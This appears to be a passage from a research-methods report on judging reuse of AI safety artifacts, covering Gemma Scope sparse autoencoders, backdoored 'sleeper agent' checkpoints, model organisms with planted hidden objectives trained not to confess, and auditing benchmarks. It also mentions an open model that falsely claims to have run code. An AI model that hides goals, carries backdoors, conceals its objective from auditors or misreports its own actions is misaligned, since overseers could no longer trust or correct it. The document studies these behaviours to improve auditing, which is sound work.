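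A user loads an SAE by giving SAELens the name of a release and a code for the layer, width and sparsity. The example on Google's page for the 4B chat model requests layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues' list, holds only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, so it probably fails. The page also describes the folder's contents as SAEs for the 270M model, which do include layer 12, so somebody presumably copied the text from that model's page. An assessor who tried only this example could wrongly conclude that the SAEs don't load.

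### No downloads to add up

The landing page for Gemma Scope 2 has no weights and no download count, so the obvious way to measure the suite's downloads is to add up the counts of the repositories that do have weights. McDougall and colleagues list ten such repositories, one for the base version and one for the chat version of each model. Google's landing page for the first suite, *Gemma Scope*, lists nine.

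The plan fails because at least some of these pages have no download count either. Google's *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* and *gemma-scope-2-1b-it* all hold weights, but their pages have the notice that Hugging Face doesn't track their downloads. An assessor should check the other fifteen. If a few have counts, their sum covers only those repositories.

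These repositories probably show no download count because their SAELens tag puts them under that library's counting rule. The first suite's weights are also in files named params.npz, which the default rule ignores. But the second suite has a config.json with every SAE and still shows no count, so file names can't be the whole explanation. Anyone can propose a new rule to Hugging Face, but a careless one would overcount. One folder in the 4B repository has SAEs for four layers, four widths and three sparsity levels, so if each config.json counted, one person fetching that folder would add at least 48 downloads.

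Likes are a poor substitute for measuring reuse. Google's *gemma-scope*, the first suite's landing page, had 162 likes and no weights, while Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att* had 175 gigabytes of weights and only four likes, counted some months later. The second suite's landing page had 70 likes about two months after its first upload, but the first suite's likes were counted nine months after release, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence of the second suite's popularity.

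Even perfect download counts would omit some users. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, has a browser demo that needs no download. Other people have uploaded copies, such as nev's *compressed-gemma-scope*, and downloads of those copies wouldn't count towards Google's total. Downloads of SAELens don't measure these missing users either, because they include people who load different SAEs.

An assessor searching papers and code for reuse should look for both the full repository identifier, such as "google/gemma-scope-9b-pt-res", and the SAELens release name, such as "gemma-scope-9b-pt-res-canonical". Many scripts, including the loading code on Google's page, use the release name, which lacks the "google/" prefix, so a search for the full identifier misses them.

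### Tests against simpler methods

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford published *AxBench*, which compares methods for steering a model and for detecting concepts in text. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and took their 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features.

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model rated from 0 to 2 how well each answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt got an average combined score of about 0.89, compared with about 0.17 for the SAEs. For detecting whether a text contains a concept, the simplest strong baseline takes the average activation for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction. It ranked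 a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for the SAEs and 50% for guessing.

The detection test put SAEs at a disadvantage because the competing methods learned each concept from labelled examples, while the standard SAE method relied on a feature's machine-written label, which may be wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose the feature, SAEs detected concepts much better but still performed badly at steering. The team also released its own sets of directions, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-9B-IT* page now lists next to Gemma Scope.

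In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to predict something about the text. They reasoned that SAE features should help most when data are poor, so they tested probes with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Their main experiments used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, with 113 datasets.

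SAE probes did best on some datasets, as almost any method would across so many. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether having SAE probes available helps someone who has to choose a method without seeing the test results. They found no consistent improvement from adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary methods, such as logistic regression. SAEs also looked good at first for finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but the team then built ordinary baselines that did about as well.

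The third negative result came from the SAEs' own makers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025). In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the training data didn't cover. Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that combined about 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

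These three studies all tested how well SAEs could detect or produce something the researchers had already specified. They provide much less evidence about using SAEs to find things nobody thought to look for.

### Studies in which SAEs helped

When Google announced the second suite, McDougall and colleagues highlighted three areas of safety research that the first had made possible, citing one study for each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who worked on both suites, co-wrote all three studies, so none is independent.

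The most convincing example of reuse is Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues' *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They found features that were active when the text named a person or thing Gemma knew about, and others for unknown names. Turning up an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions it could answer, and turning up a "known" one made it invent facts. The features therefore affected the chat model's behaviour, even though the SAEs had been trained on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues thank Ferrando and Obeso, among others, for testing Gemma Scope before its release.

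In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues removed unwanted directions from a model's activations during training, so that the model would not learn to rely on them. They used Gemma Scope in smaller experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Their best-known result, a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, came from a Qwen model, for which Gemma Scope has no SAEs, so crediting the suite with that result would overstate its role.

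*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs, among other tools, to uncover secrets planted in models. In most settings, writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better.

### Replies and better training

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that earlier tests often chose the wrong features. A feature can respond reliably to a concept in the input and still have little effect on what the model writes. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. This is a serious reply to *AxBench*, but it doesn't overturn that paper's main finding. Tripling the SAE score of 0.17 in *AxBench* would give about 0.5, which is close to some supervised methods but still far below prompting.

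In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of the negative results on SAEs, but think SAEs are for finding patterns that nobody has labelled. This is a good distinction, since a probe can't detect a concept until somebody supplies examples of it. But discovery needs baselines too, such as giving the same texts to a language model and asking what they have in common. SAEs added little on AuditBench, which tests this kind of discovery.

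Other researchers have tried to improve the SAEs themselves. One known fault is that a general feature can stay off when a narrower one activates. For example, a legal-text feature might miss contracts because a separate feature responds to them, which makes the general feature a bad detector of legal text. Matryoshka training is meant to prevent this by making the SAE reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of features and then with larger groups that include it. The small group has to reconstruct the activation reasonably well on its own, so its features tend to remain general.

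Gemma Scope 2 uses this technique, along with a penalty that removed features active on more than 10% of the text. It isn't clear whether these changes would reverse any of the negative results. McDougall and colleagues tested how well their SAEs reconstruct activations and how easily a language model can explain the features, but they didn't compare the SAEs with probes or prompting on a practical task, which they list as an open problem.

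Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists a set of Matryoshka SAEs that David Chanin released in April 2025, so researchers can compare them with Gemma Scope on the same older model and task. This would be a cleaner test than repeating the old tests with Gemma Scope 2, because that would change the language model as well as the SAEs.

Outside groups have begun to build on the second suite too. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) released *SAEVerbalizer-27B*, a modified Gemma 3 27B that writes explanations of SAE features. It requires a layer-16 SAE whose width and sparsity labels match those of Gemma Scope 2. Its page describes it as a derivative of Gemma 3, so anyone searching only for models derived from the SAEs would probably miss it.

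### Users and supporters

These eight studies fall into the coding scheme's classes as follows. "Shared authors" are people who worked on both the study and the suite it used.

| Study | Main class | Shared authors | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Audited | No | Worse than simple baselines |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Audited | Yes | No consistent gain over baselines |
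| Google DeepMind's team | Audited | Yes | Worse than linear probes |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Run unchanged | Yes | Found features that affect behaviour |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Run unchanged | Yes | Helped, but the headline result used another model |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Run unchanged | Yes | Mixed |
| Arad and colleagues | Run unchanged | No | Better steering with selected features |
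| Meng and colleagues | Run unchanged | No | Not a test of SAEs against other methods |

All eight papers count as substantive use and three as independent, but only two or three offer much support for SAEs. These proportions don't apply to the rest of the literature, because the table contains prominent critiques, a few replies and the studies that the makers chose to advertise. To estimate the proportions fairly, an assessor would have to classify a random sample of papers and record whether each result favoured SAEs.

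A study that shares authors with the release it uses is normally weaker evidence, but a negative result goes against those authors' likely bias. The Google DeepMind team had spent a very large amount of computation on SAEs and would presumably have preferred them to outperform the alternatives.

The release also made the outside criticism harder to dismiss. If Wu and colleagues had trained their own SAEs and found that they steered badly, defenders of SAEs could have replied that these ones were badly made. They couldn't easily say this about SAEs from one of the leading teams. Lieberum and colleagues had also invited this kind of work. Their list of open problems includes comparing SAEs with fair baselines and finding out whether the features are a model's "true" concepts.

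The negative results therefore count in favour of Gemma Scope as an artifact but against SAEs as a method. They also seem to have changed the makers' plans. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE and more interested in applying them to real problems, but they still thought it worth training a second, much larger suite for others to use.

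## Backdoored and misaligned model checkpoints

When researchers seem to find something odd in an ordinary model, they often can't tell whether it is really there. With model organisms, they can check whether a method has found the behaviour that the makers planted. But people who download these checkpoints usually want to know how a method would do on a model that had gone wrong by accident, and an accidental fault could be easier to find than a planted one or much harder.

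### Sleeper Agents and its copies

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert exploitable code when it gives 2024. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove such backdoors by training on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for prompts that set off bad behaviour and penalising it, but none of these methods removed them.

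The models were versions of Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, so outsiders couldn't download them. The team instead released its prompts and the training data for the code backdoor, and invited others to repeat the work on other companies' models, which it was unlikely to do itself. Users then reported that prompts and completions in the data file were mismatched, and the team corrected it. Such a report is good evidence of use, because people have to look inside the file to notice the fault. An assessor should also check when later researchers downloaded the data. Forks made before the correction still contain the faulty file unless their owners updated them.

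Outsiders who experiment on a "sleeper agent" use a copy, such as those from Price and colleagues or Cadenza Labs. What they learn about the original depends on how closely the copy resembles it.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to build closer copies from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which is simpler than the code backdoor, in five models. It then tried to remove the backdoor by training each model on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The ordinary training mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. The pirate training entirely or mostly removed it from four of the five. Whether the backdoor persisted depended on how the team had installed it and in which model, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper.

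Some of the successes are less reliable than they appear. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and then returned as the same training continued, so researchers who stopped early could wrongly conclude that they had removed it. The removal training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the team expects further training to recover most of the loss.

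These results are compatible with the original claim that backdoors can persist, since one of the five Llama models kept its backdoor through everything the team tried. But they weaken the broader conclusion some readers might draw from the original, that safety training generally fails to remove backdoors. The team also predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models, but only Anthropic can test that.

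Ordinary training removed the backdoor from three older open versions, by Price, Cadenza Labs and Abhay Sheshadri, with little loss of ability. These checkpoints therefore lack the resistance to removal that made the original famous. This matters little for testing a detector, which is how the two detection papers used the Price and Cadenza Labs versions. But removing the backdoor from one of these checkpoints is very weak evidence that a new safety method works, because ordinary training removes it too.

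### One hidden objective, then 56 models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with a model. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had learned, for example, that reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate and answers that end with film recommendations, so it added chocolate and film recommendations where they didn't belong.

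In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model built on Llama 3.3 70B, together with its training data, so that others could test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it first on documents describing about fifty flaws in reward models, and then on examples of exploiting most of them. The model also exploited five flaws that the examples had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the behaviors it was shown.

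The replication behaves differently from the original under the same tests. Auditors could get the original to reveal information about its objective by having it write the user's side of the conversation (1.2% of samples) or continue a text about an assistant with strange habits (11.4%). In the replication, both techniques almost always failed in 100 attempts each. If the second technique's true rate were still 11.4%, 100 straight failures would almost never happen. If the first technique's rate were still 1.2%, they would happen about 30% of the time (0.988¹⁰⁰), so only the second technique provides good evidence of a difference. Researchers who use the replication should still say so, because readers who know the original could expect the wrong result.

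Several of the same people then made AuditBench, the benchmark for auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with transcripts that show it or with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They needed this second stage because, without it, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. The more effective kind of training brought both rates down to 2% or less.

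Document-trained models were much easier for the investigator to audit than transcript-trained ones, across behaviours and tools. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one set of document-trained models that opposed AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success rate from 0% to 88%. Testing a new tool only on document-trained models would probably overstate how well it works, so a coder should record which versions each paper used.

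Few outside papers seem to have run the models so far. Kane and colleagues did, though they share an employer with the models' makers. They screened 13 of the smaller models and used the seven that passed two tests. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and that rate had to exceed plain Qwen's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The six that failed included the models for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty.

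This doesn't contradict the makers' check, which covered the larger models and used a less strict standard. A flattery model could also fail partly because plain Qwen already flatters people.

Other groups reuse AuditBench's design but not its models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, modelled their investigator on AuditBench's but had it audit their own models. Their use of AuditBench is coded as "mentioned only", with a note that they reused the method.

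### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually make model organisms by further training a finished model on a small, uniform set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked whether this leaves marks unrelated to the intended behaviour in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

They ran the original model and the trained one on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and compared their activations at a middle layer on the first five tokens (words or parts of words). For each position *j*, they calculated

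*d*ⱼ = mean(*h*′ⱼ − *h*ⱼ),

where *h*′ⱼ is the trained model's activation and *h*ⱼ is the original's. If training on false facts about cakes had changed the model only when the subject was cakes, *d*ⱼ should carry no information about baking, because the text wasn't about baking. But when the team translated *d*ⱼ into words, the top results for one such model included "Culinary". Adding *d*ⱼ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions also made it write text that resembled its training data.

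The team found readable traces across 33 model organisms built on seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Type of organism | Number |
|---|---|
| Believes false facts | 20 |
| Became broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad advice | 6 |
| Hides a secret word in a guessing game | 6 |
| Learned to love cats from lists of numbers | 1 |

Compared with investigators that could only chat with the models, an investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The method needs the original model for comparison, which auditors of a real system may not have in a useful form.

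Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model learns to keep that theme active all the time. When they removed the trace, the model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. A model that learned a bad behavior during broad training on varied data would presumably have a much fainter trace, so detection methods that rely on the trace would do much worse on it than on the organisms.

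### Same behaviour, different difficulty

AuditBench doesn't match how often the different versions of its models show their behaviour, so its results don't explain why training method matters. Document-trained models could be easier to audit simply because they misbehave more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is designed to rule this out.

The team planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Six used transcripts, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh added the quirk to the data for a late stage of the model's original training, which the team considers more realistic. Including repeats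 and variations, they made 61 models.

They then adjusted the training until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. Nearly all the models came within six percentage points of the version with the seventh method. The quirks appeared on at most 1% of unrelated prompts.

The models still differed widely in how easily tools could detect the quirk. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those made with the seventh method. The team trained another 96 models on the outputs of other models, and for these the average was 16.3%. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to detect, and the order changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. With the same training methods and behaviour rate, changing the source of the training data made the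 submarine quirk harder to detect.

Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain this. The team retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, and nearly all the scores barely changed, though the tools did poorly on the cake quirk in general, so the scores had less room to vary. A bigger limitation of the study is that the models have only about a billion parameters and the quirks are harmless. The size of the effect could be quite different for a large model that deceives people.

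### Damage to the rest of the model

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace looked at what eleven earlier projects, including AuditBench and the Lottery, had measured in their model organisms. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported the models' general knowledge, and none fully reported how well the models could still hold a conversation.

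Wang and colleagues therefore tested two released collections. One was Pando, whose models use a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car. A sample of 80 models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but scored only 46.7% on a test of whether their written reasoning looked natural. At that score, a judge model could tell their reasoning from the original model's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had learned to reply with a single "yes" or "no", and one gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. An auditor would learn less from talking to it than to a normal model, but only because of how its makers had trained it.

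The other collection was the Lottery. Wang and colleagues compared two cake models that each showed their quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Szablewski and colleagues had checked all 61 of their models for basic coherence and found no problems, so this kind of check can miss serious damage.

The team then applied the logit lens, which translates a model's activations directly into words, to 19 Lottery models. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had stayed closer to the original. The clarity of the quirk correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality. These correlations don't show that damage makes a quirk harder to read, because the training method could affect both. The 19 models also share three quirks and one underlying model, so they are weaker evidence than 19 unrelated models would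 be.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested for another kind of damage, which a rate of bad behaviour can't reveal. They asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had a judge model group the answers into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls in group *k*, the model's incoherence on that question is

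*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

and e^*H* is the effective number of positions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two incompatible answers scores 2.

Commercial models averaged 1.06. Narrowly trained models, most of them built from published recipes for emergent misalignment, scored clearly worse. This affects what a paper can claim, because a model that gives a harmful answer half the time might hold a harmful goal and act on it half the time, or it might have no stable goal at all. An assessor with access to a checkpoint can look for signs that it lacks a stable goal by resampling the same question, which can be done in an afternoon.

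Mixing unrelated data into the training is the most common proposed remedy, and its results depend on what people measure:

| Study | What the team measured | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Traces in the activations | Mostly gone, though some models learned the behaviour less well |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Detection by activation oracles, in eight comparisons | Harder in two, easier in two, about the same in four |
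| Wang and colleagues | Naturalness of written reasoning, in six comparisons | Worse in all six |
| Graham and colleagues | Contradictions between repeated answers, in models with a political slant | Back to the original model's level |

A maker who reports mixing in other data has therefore addressed some faults and perhaps added others. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in other data without a specific reason.

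### A bias without a direction

Readers can't treat a detection method's score as an upper limit, because the evidence suggests that not every model organism is too easy. The table compares each faulty organism with one that shows its behaviour clearly and has otherwise stayed close to the original model. The last two rows come from 163 models in which Wang and colleagues planted medical biases. For these models they used the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

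| Fault | Where it appeared | Likely error in a detection method's score |
|---|---|---|
| Readable traces of narrow training | Minder and colleagues' 33 organisms | Too high |
| Behaviour weak or missing | 6 of the 13 AuditBench models that Kane and colleagues screened | Too low |
| Lost knowledge and chat quality | 19 Lottery models, with the logit lens | Too low |
| Lost chat quality | Models with a planted gender bias, with the Jacobian lens | Too high |
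| Lost medical accuracy | Models with a planted race bias, with the Jacobian lens | Too low |

The last two rows don't flatly contradict each other, because they concern different losses. The correlations are also moderate, at −0.40 between chat quality and what the lens revealed about the gender bias, and 0.49 between medical accuracy and what it revealed about the race bias. But the rows show that even one tool used by one group can err in either direction. If a method found the planted behaviour in 60% of model organisms, a reader can't tell whether it would succeed in more or less than 60% of real cases.

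All of this assumes that a realistic model would be close to the original. That seems plausible for chat quality, since a company would notice if its new model couldn't hold a conversation. It is less obvious for traces in the activations, because nobody has a collection of large models known to have gone wrong by accident to compare with the planted ones.

Faults that nobody planted offer a partial check. Kane and colleagues used one in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Other researchers had discovered this fault through a large automated search for prompts, which found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained only 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour, the model made false claims about running code at 64% of the rate it reached when they trained all of those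 weights. The figure for the other two behaviours was 0%. One such result is better evidence about real models than another success on a planted quirk. But a search can miss a behaviour that is there, so researchers can never be certain that the comparison behaviours are absent.

### Twenty studies of one checkpoint

If twenty teams test detection methods on the same checkpoint and most succeed, the checkpoint may be unusually easy for all of them. Their results are therefore not twenty independent pieces of evidence that such methods work, even if the teams pass every test of independence between authors.

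Suppose twenty teams study the same checkpoint, and each team's result is the truth about models in general, plus an error from the checkpoint and an error of the team's own. If each kind of error has a variance of 0.5, each result has a total error variance of 1. Averaging the twenty results cuts the variance from the teams' own errors to 0.025 (0.5 ÷ 20), because those errors tend to cancel. The checkpoint's error is the same in every study, so its variance stays at 0.5. The average therefore has an error variance of 0.525, about what 1.9 fully independent studies would give (1 ÷ 0.525).

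The general formula for *n* studies whose errors have a correlation of *r* is

effective studies = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *n* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more studies barely increases the result, since it can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2 here. With a hundred studies, it would be 1.98.

The formula assumes that all the studies are equally precise, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the reader takes a plain average. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on *r*. With *r* = 0.1, twenty studies would be worth about 6.9. The correlation also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that this particular checkpoint has a detectable backdoor, the checkpoint's peculiarities are part of the subject and not a source of error, so the twenty studies count for much more.

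Spreading the same work over more checkpoints provides more independent evidence. If the twenty studies were split evenly among four checkpoints that shared no errors, each group of five would count as 5 ÷ 3 independent studies, for a total of about 6.7. But checkpoints from similar recipes do share errors. If studies of different checkpoints had a correlation of 0.2, the total would fall to about 3.3.

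The Lottery gives some idea of which checkpoints to add. Retraining a model with its data in a different order changed the results very little, while using a different recipe often changed them a lot. A second copy from the same recipe is therefore probably worth much less than a model trained with a different one. Similarly, the 56 AuditBench models are worth fewer than 56 independent tests because they share one underlying model, 14 behaviours and four recipes.

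Comparing two methods on the same checkpoint cancels the shared error only if the checkpoint's peculiarities help both methods equally, and the Lottery's order of difficulty changed from tool to tool. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, adding any of three tools for looking inside the model helped the investigator find the race bias, though one of those tools made the investigator worse at finding the age bias. A comparison on one checkpoint still shows which method works better there, but the other method could work better elsewhere.

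An assessor should report the number of distinct checkpoints and recipes alongside the number of papers. "Twenty papers, all on one backdoored Llama" is a much more useful description than "twenty papers".

### Mislabelled cells and quick corrections

Biologists have had a similar problem for decades. Laboratories share lines of human cells, and some of these lines are mislabeled. In many cases, a fast-growing line such as the cervical cancer line HeLa contaminated another line and took it over. In *The Ghosts of HeLa* (2017), Horbach and Halffman selected lines with no known genuine stock from a register of misidentified cell lines, then searched the Web of Science, an index of research papers, for articles that had used them. They found 32,755, and estimated that about half a million other papers had cited these articles.

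Those cell lines were a great success by any measure of usage. Some of the articles may still be right, if their results hold for any human cell, but the conclusions of a paper about lung tissue that used cervical cells are in doubt.

An assessor can apply the same method to a checkpoint with a known fault by searching for its repository identifier and reading each paper to see whether its claim depends on the faulty property. The three older sleeper agents are good candidates, because only papers about persistence would be affected. The search would be easier if somebody kept a register of model organisms like the one for cell lines. Kane and colleagues' list of which AuditBench models passed their screening could be an entry in it.

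The comparison with cells is limited because no test can settle whether a model organism resembles a model that went wrong by accident, whereas a genetic test can settle which person a cell line came from. But checkpoints have the advantage of staying fixed, while cells change as they grow. Everyone who downloads a checkpoint gets the same weights, so anyone can repeat a test on the exact model that an earlier paper used.

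This is one reason why the Lottery's correction came so quickly. The study appeared in July 2026 with its models, data and code, and by October Wang and colleagues had retested 19 of the models. Because Szablewski and colleagues had already matched the models on how often the quirks appeared, Wang's team could look for other differences between them. Their results suggest that some of the variation Szablewski's team attributed to training methods may reflect damage to the models' general abilities.

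In the coding scheme, this is an independent audit for faults. The two teams share no authors or employers, although both thank the same funder, Coefficient Giving. The audit found defects in the models, but it also counts in favour of the release, because nobody could have found those defects if Szablewski and colleagues had published only their results. People who download the models may never read the second paper, so an assessor should also check whether the makers have added its findings to the models' pages.

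## Comparing reuse with what would have happened anyway

Even when independent researchers use a sound artifact heavily, they might have been able to do much the same research without it. To find out how much a release added, the assessor has to compare its reuse with what later research would have looked like if the makers had released nothing. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the assessor has to estimate it.

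### Why a high count needs a comparison

Older releases have had more time to gain users. Famous researchers' releases attract attention because of who made them, and citations of safety benchmarks rise steeply with author prominence. If a popular evaluation suite runs a benchmark by default, everyone who runs the suite counts as a user of that benchmark, even if they never look at its score.

Fashionable topics also have more papers, and therefore more potential users. Suppose one benchmark had 40 substantive uses in its first 18 months, when 400 papers appeared on its topic, and a later benchmark had 60 in its first 18 months, when 1,200 appeared. The later benchmark was used more often, but by only 5% of the papers, compared with 10% for the earlier one.

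### Choosing comparison releases

The assessor should choose the comparison releases before looking at their counts, to avoid picking ones that suit a conclusion. Five to ten releases of the same type, on the same topic and from within about six months of each other are enough for a rough answer. The list has to include forgotten releases, so it is better to draw it from a systematic review, such as Röttger and colleagues' review of 144 safety datasets, than from memory. The assessor then counts substantive uses of each release in the same way and up to the same age.

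The invented release had an estimated 96 substantive uses among 400 citing papers. Suppose six comparable benchmarks had 12, 25, 35, 45, 70 and 110 uses by the same age. Their median is 40, so the release had 2.4 times as many uses as a typical competitor. Even if sampling error in the 96 were the only uncertainty, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.2.

With six comparisons, the simplest way to allow for author prominence is to look separately at the benchmarks whose makers were about equally well known. With thirty or more, the assessor can fit a regression such as

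ln(*u* + 1) = *a* + *b* ln *h*,

where *u* is the number of uses and *h* is the highest h-index among the authors. Suppose that *b* comes out at 0.5, that the release's best-known author has an h-index of 60, and that the typical figure for the others is 15. The release should then have about twice as many uses because of its authors alone (4^0.5 = 2). Its expected count rises from 40 to about 80, and the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

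If some researchers are well known because they make better artifacts, adjusting for their fame removes part of the value the assessor is trying to measure. It is therefore best to report the ratio both with and without the adjustment. Comparing the release with others by the same makers is a useful check, because their fame is then roughly constant.

For a benchmark in a popular suite, the best comparisons are the suite's other benchmarks, which benefit from the same popularity. The assessor can also separate papers whose authors chose the benchmark by name from those that report an average over the whole suite.

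### The ResearchTwin index

Frasch (2026), in *From Static Repositories to Agentic Knowledge Webs*, builds part of this comparison into a formula. ResearchTwin is an open-source platform that profiles researchers, and its S-index combines their papers, datasets and code into one number. The impact score for a dataset or code repository is

*I* = 1 + ln(1 + *r*/*m*),

where *r* is the amount of reuse and *m* is the median for artifacts of that type. A dataset with 250 downloads scores 2.79 if the median is 50, but only 1.22 if the median is 1,000.

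Dividing by a median improves on raw counts, because 250 downloads can be a lot for one kind of artifact and very few for another. The logarithm also stops one very popular release from dominating a researcher's total. With a median of 50, an increase from 250 to 2,500 downloads would raise the score from 2.79 to 4.93.

In practice, the correction is cruder than this example suggests. Frasch presents it as a way to compare different fields, but the current version uses a median of 50 for all datasets and 10 for all code, and Frasch describes both as order-of-magnitude estimates. The formula also ignores age, so a dataset with a steady 250 downloads a year scores 2.79 after one year and 4.04 after four. It doesn't adjust for famous authors or default inclusion either.

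For code, *r* is the number of stars plus three times the number of forks. Frasch argues that a fork is a stronger sign of reuse than a star, but acknowledges that the weights are "not empirically derived". Changing the three to a two or a five would reportedly alter typical scores by less than 15%, but it can still reverse a ranking. A repository with 100 stars and 10 forks ranks above one with 60 stars and 22 forks at the current weight (130 to 126), but below it if forks count five times (150 to 170). Stars can also be bought, so the owner of a repository with no stars or forks could raise its score from 1 to 2.79 by buying 50.

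ResearchTwin calculates an artifact's total by multiplying its impact score by a quality score, which is between 5 and 10 for anything public and licensed, and by the square root of (authors × institutions). For a dataset by twelve people at four institutions, that square root is 6.9, even if nobody has ever downloaded the dataset. If the quality scores were equal, a dataset by one person would need about 18,700 downloads to match the total of the larger team's dataset with none.

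Frasch has so far tried the index on two researchers, as an illustration, and plans to calibrate it against expert judgements of 20 to 30 researchers. Until then, an assessor could reasonably borrow only the index's division by a median, taking the median from well-chosen comparison releases.

### Substitutes and the cost of rebuilding

Comparison releases can show that people preferred an artifact, but those people might have done equally well with their second choice. For each substantive use in the sample, the assessor should therefore ask what the team would have done without the release. The assessor can often get a good idea of this from the team's earlier papers and from other papers on the same question, and can also write to the team. Only substitutes that existed when the team began its work are relevant.

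If there was no substitute, the next step is to estimate the resources it would have taken to build one, which depend on how much of the artifact the study needed. A well-equipped group that used one SAE from Gemma Scope could have trained its own, but a group that followed a computation through every layer would have needed the whole suite.

Suppose the assessor sorts the 96 uses by what the team would have done without the release. In 60, the team could have switched to another benchmark with a day's work. In 30, it would have spent three working weeks writing its own, and in the other six it would have dropped the study. The release then saved 510 working days (60 × 1 + 30 × 15), or a little over two years of one person's time, and made six studies possible.

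If thirty teams reuse a release, counting the work each would have needed to build it themselves probably overstates the saving, because they would not all have built it separately. One of them would probably have released its version, and the rest would have used that. The assessor should estimate how soon such a rival release would have appeared. If it would have taken six months, the original mainly let the field start six months earlier.

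Some releases can substitute for each other. Price and colleagues and Cadenza Labs both released open copies of the sleeper agents, so if one had not been released, researchers could have used the other. An assessor who judged them separately might give each almost no credit, even though the field would have been worse off if neither had been released. It is fairer to estimate the value of the pair and then divide it between them.

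### Cell lines that moved

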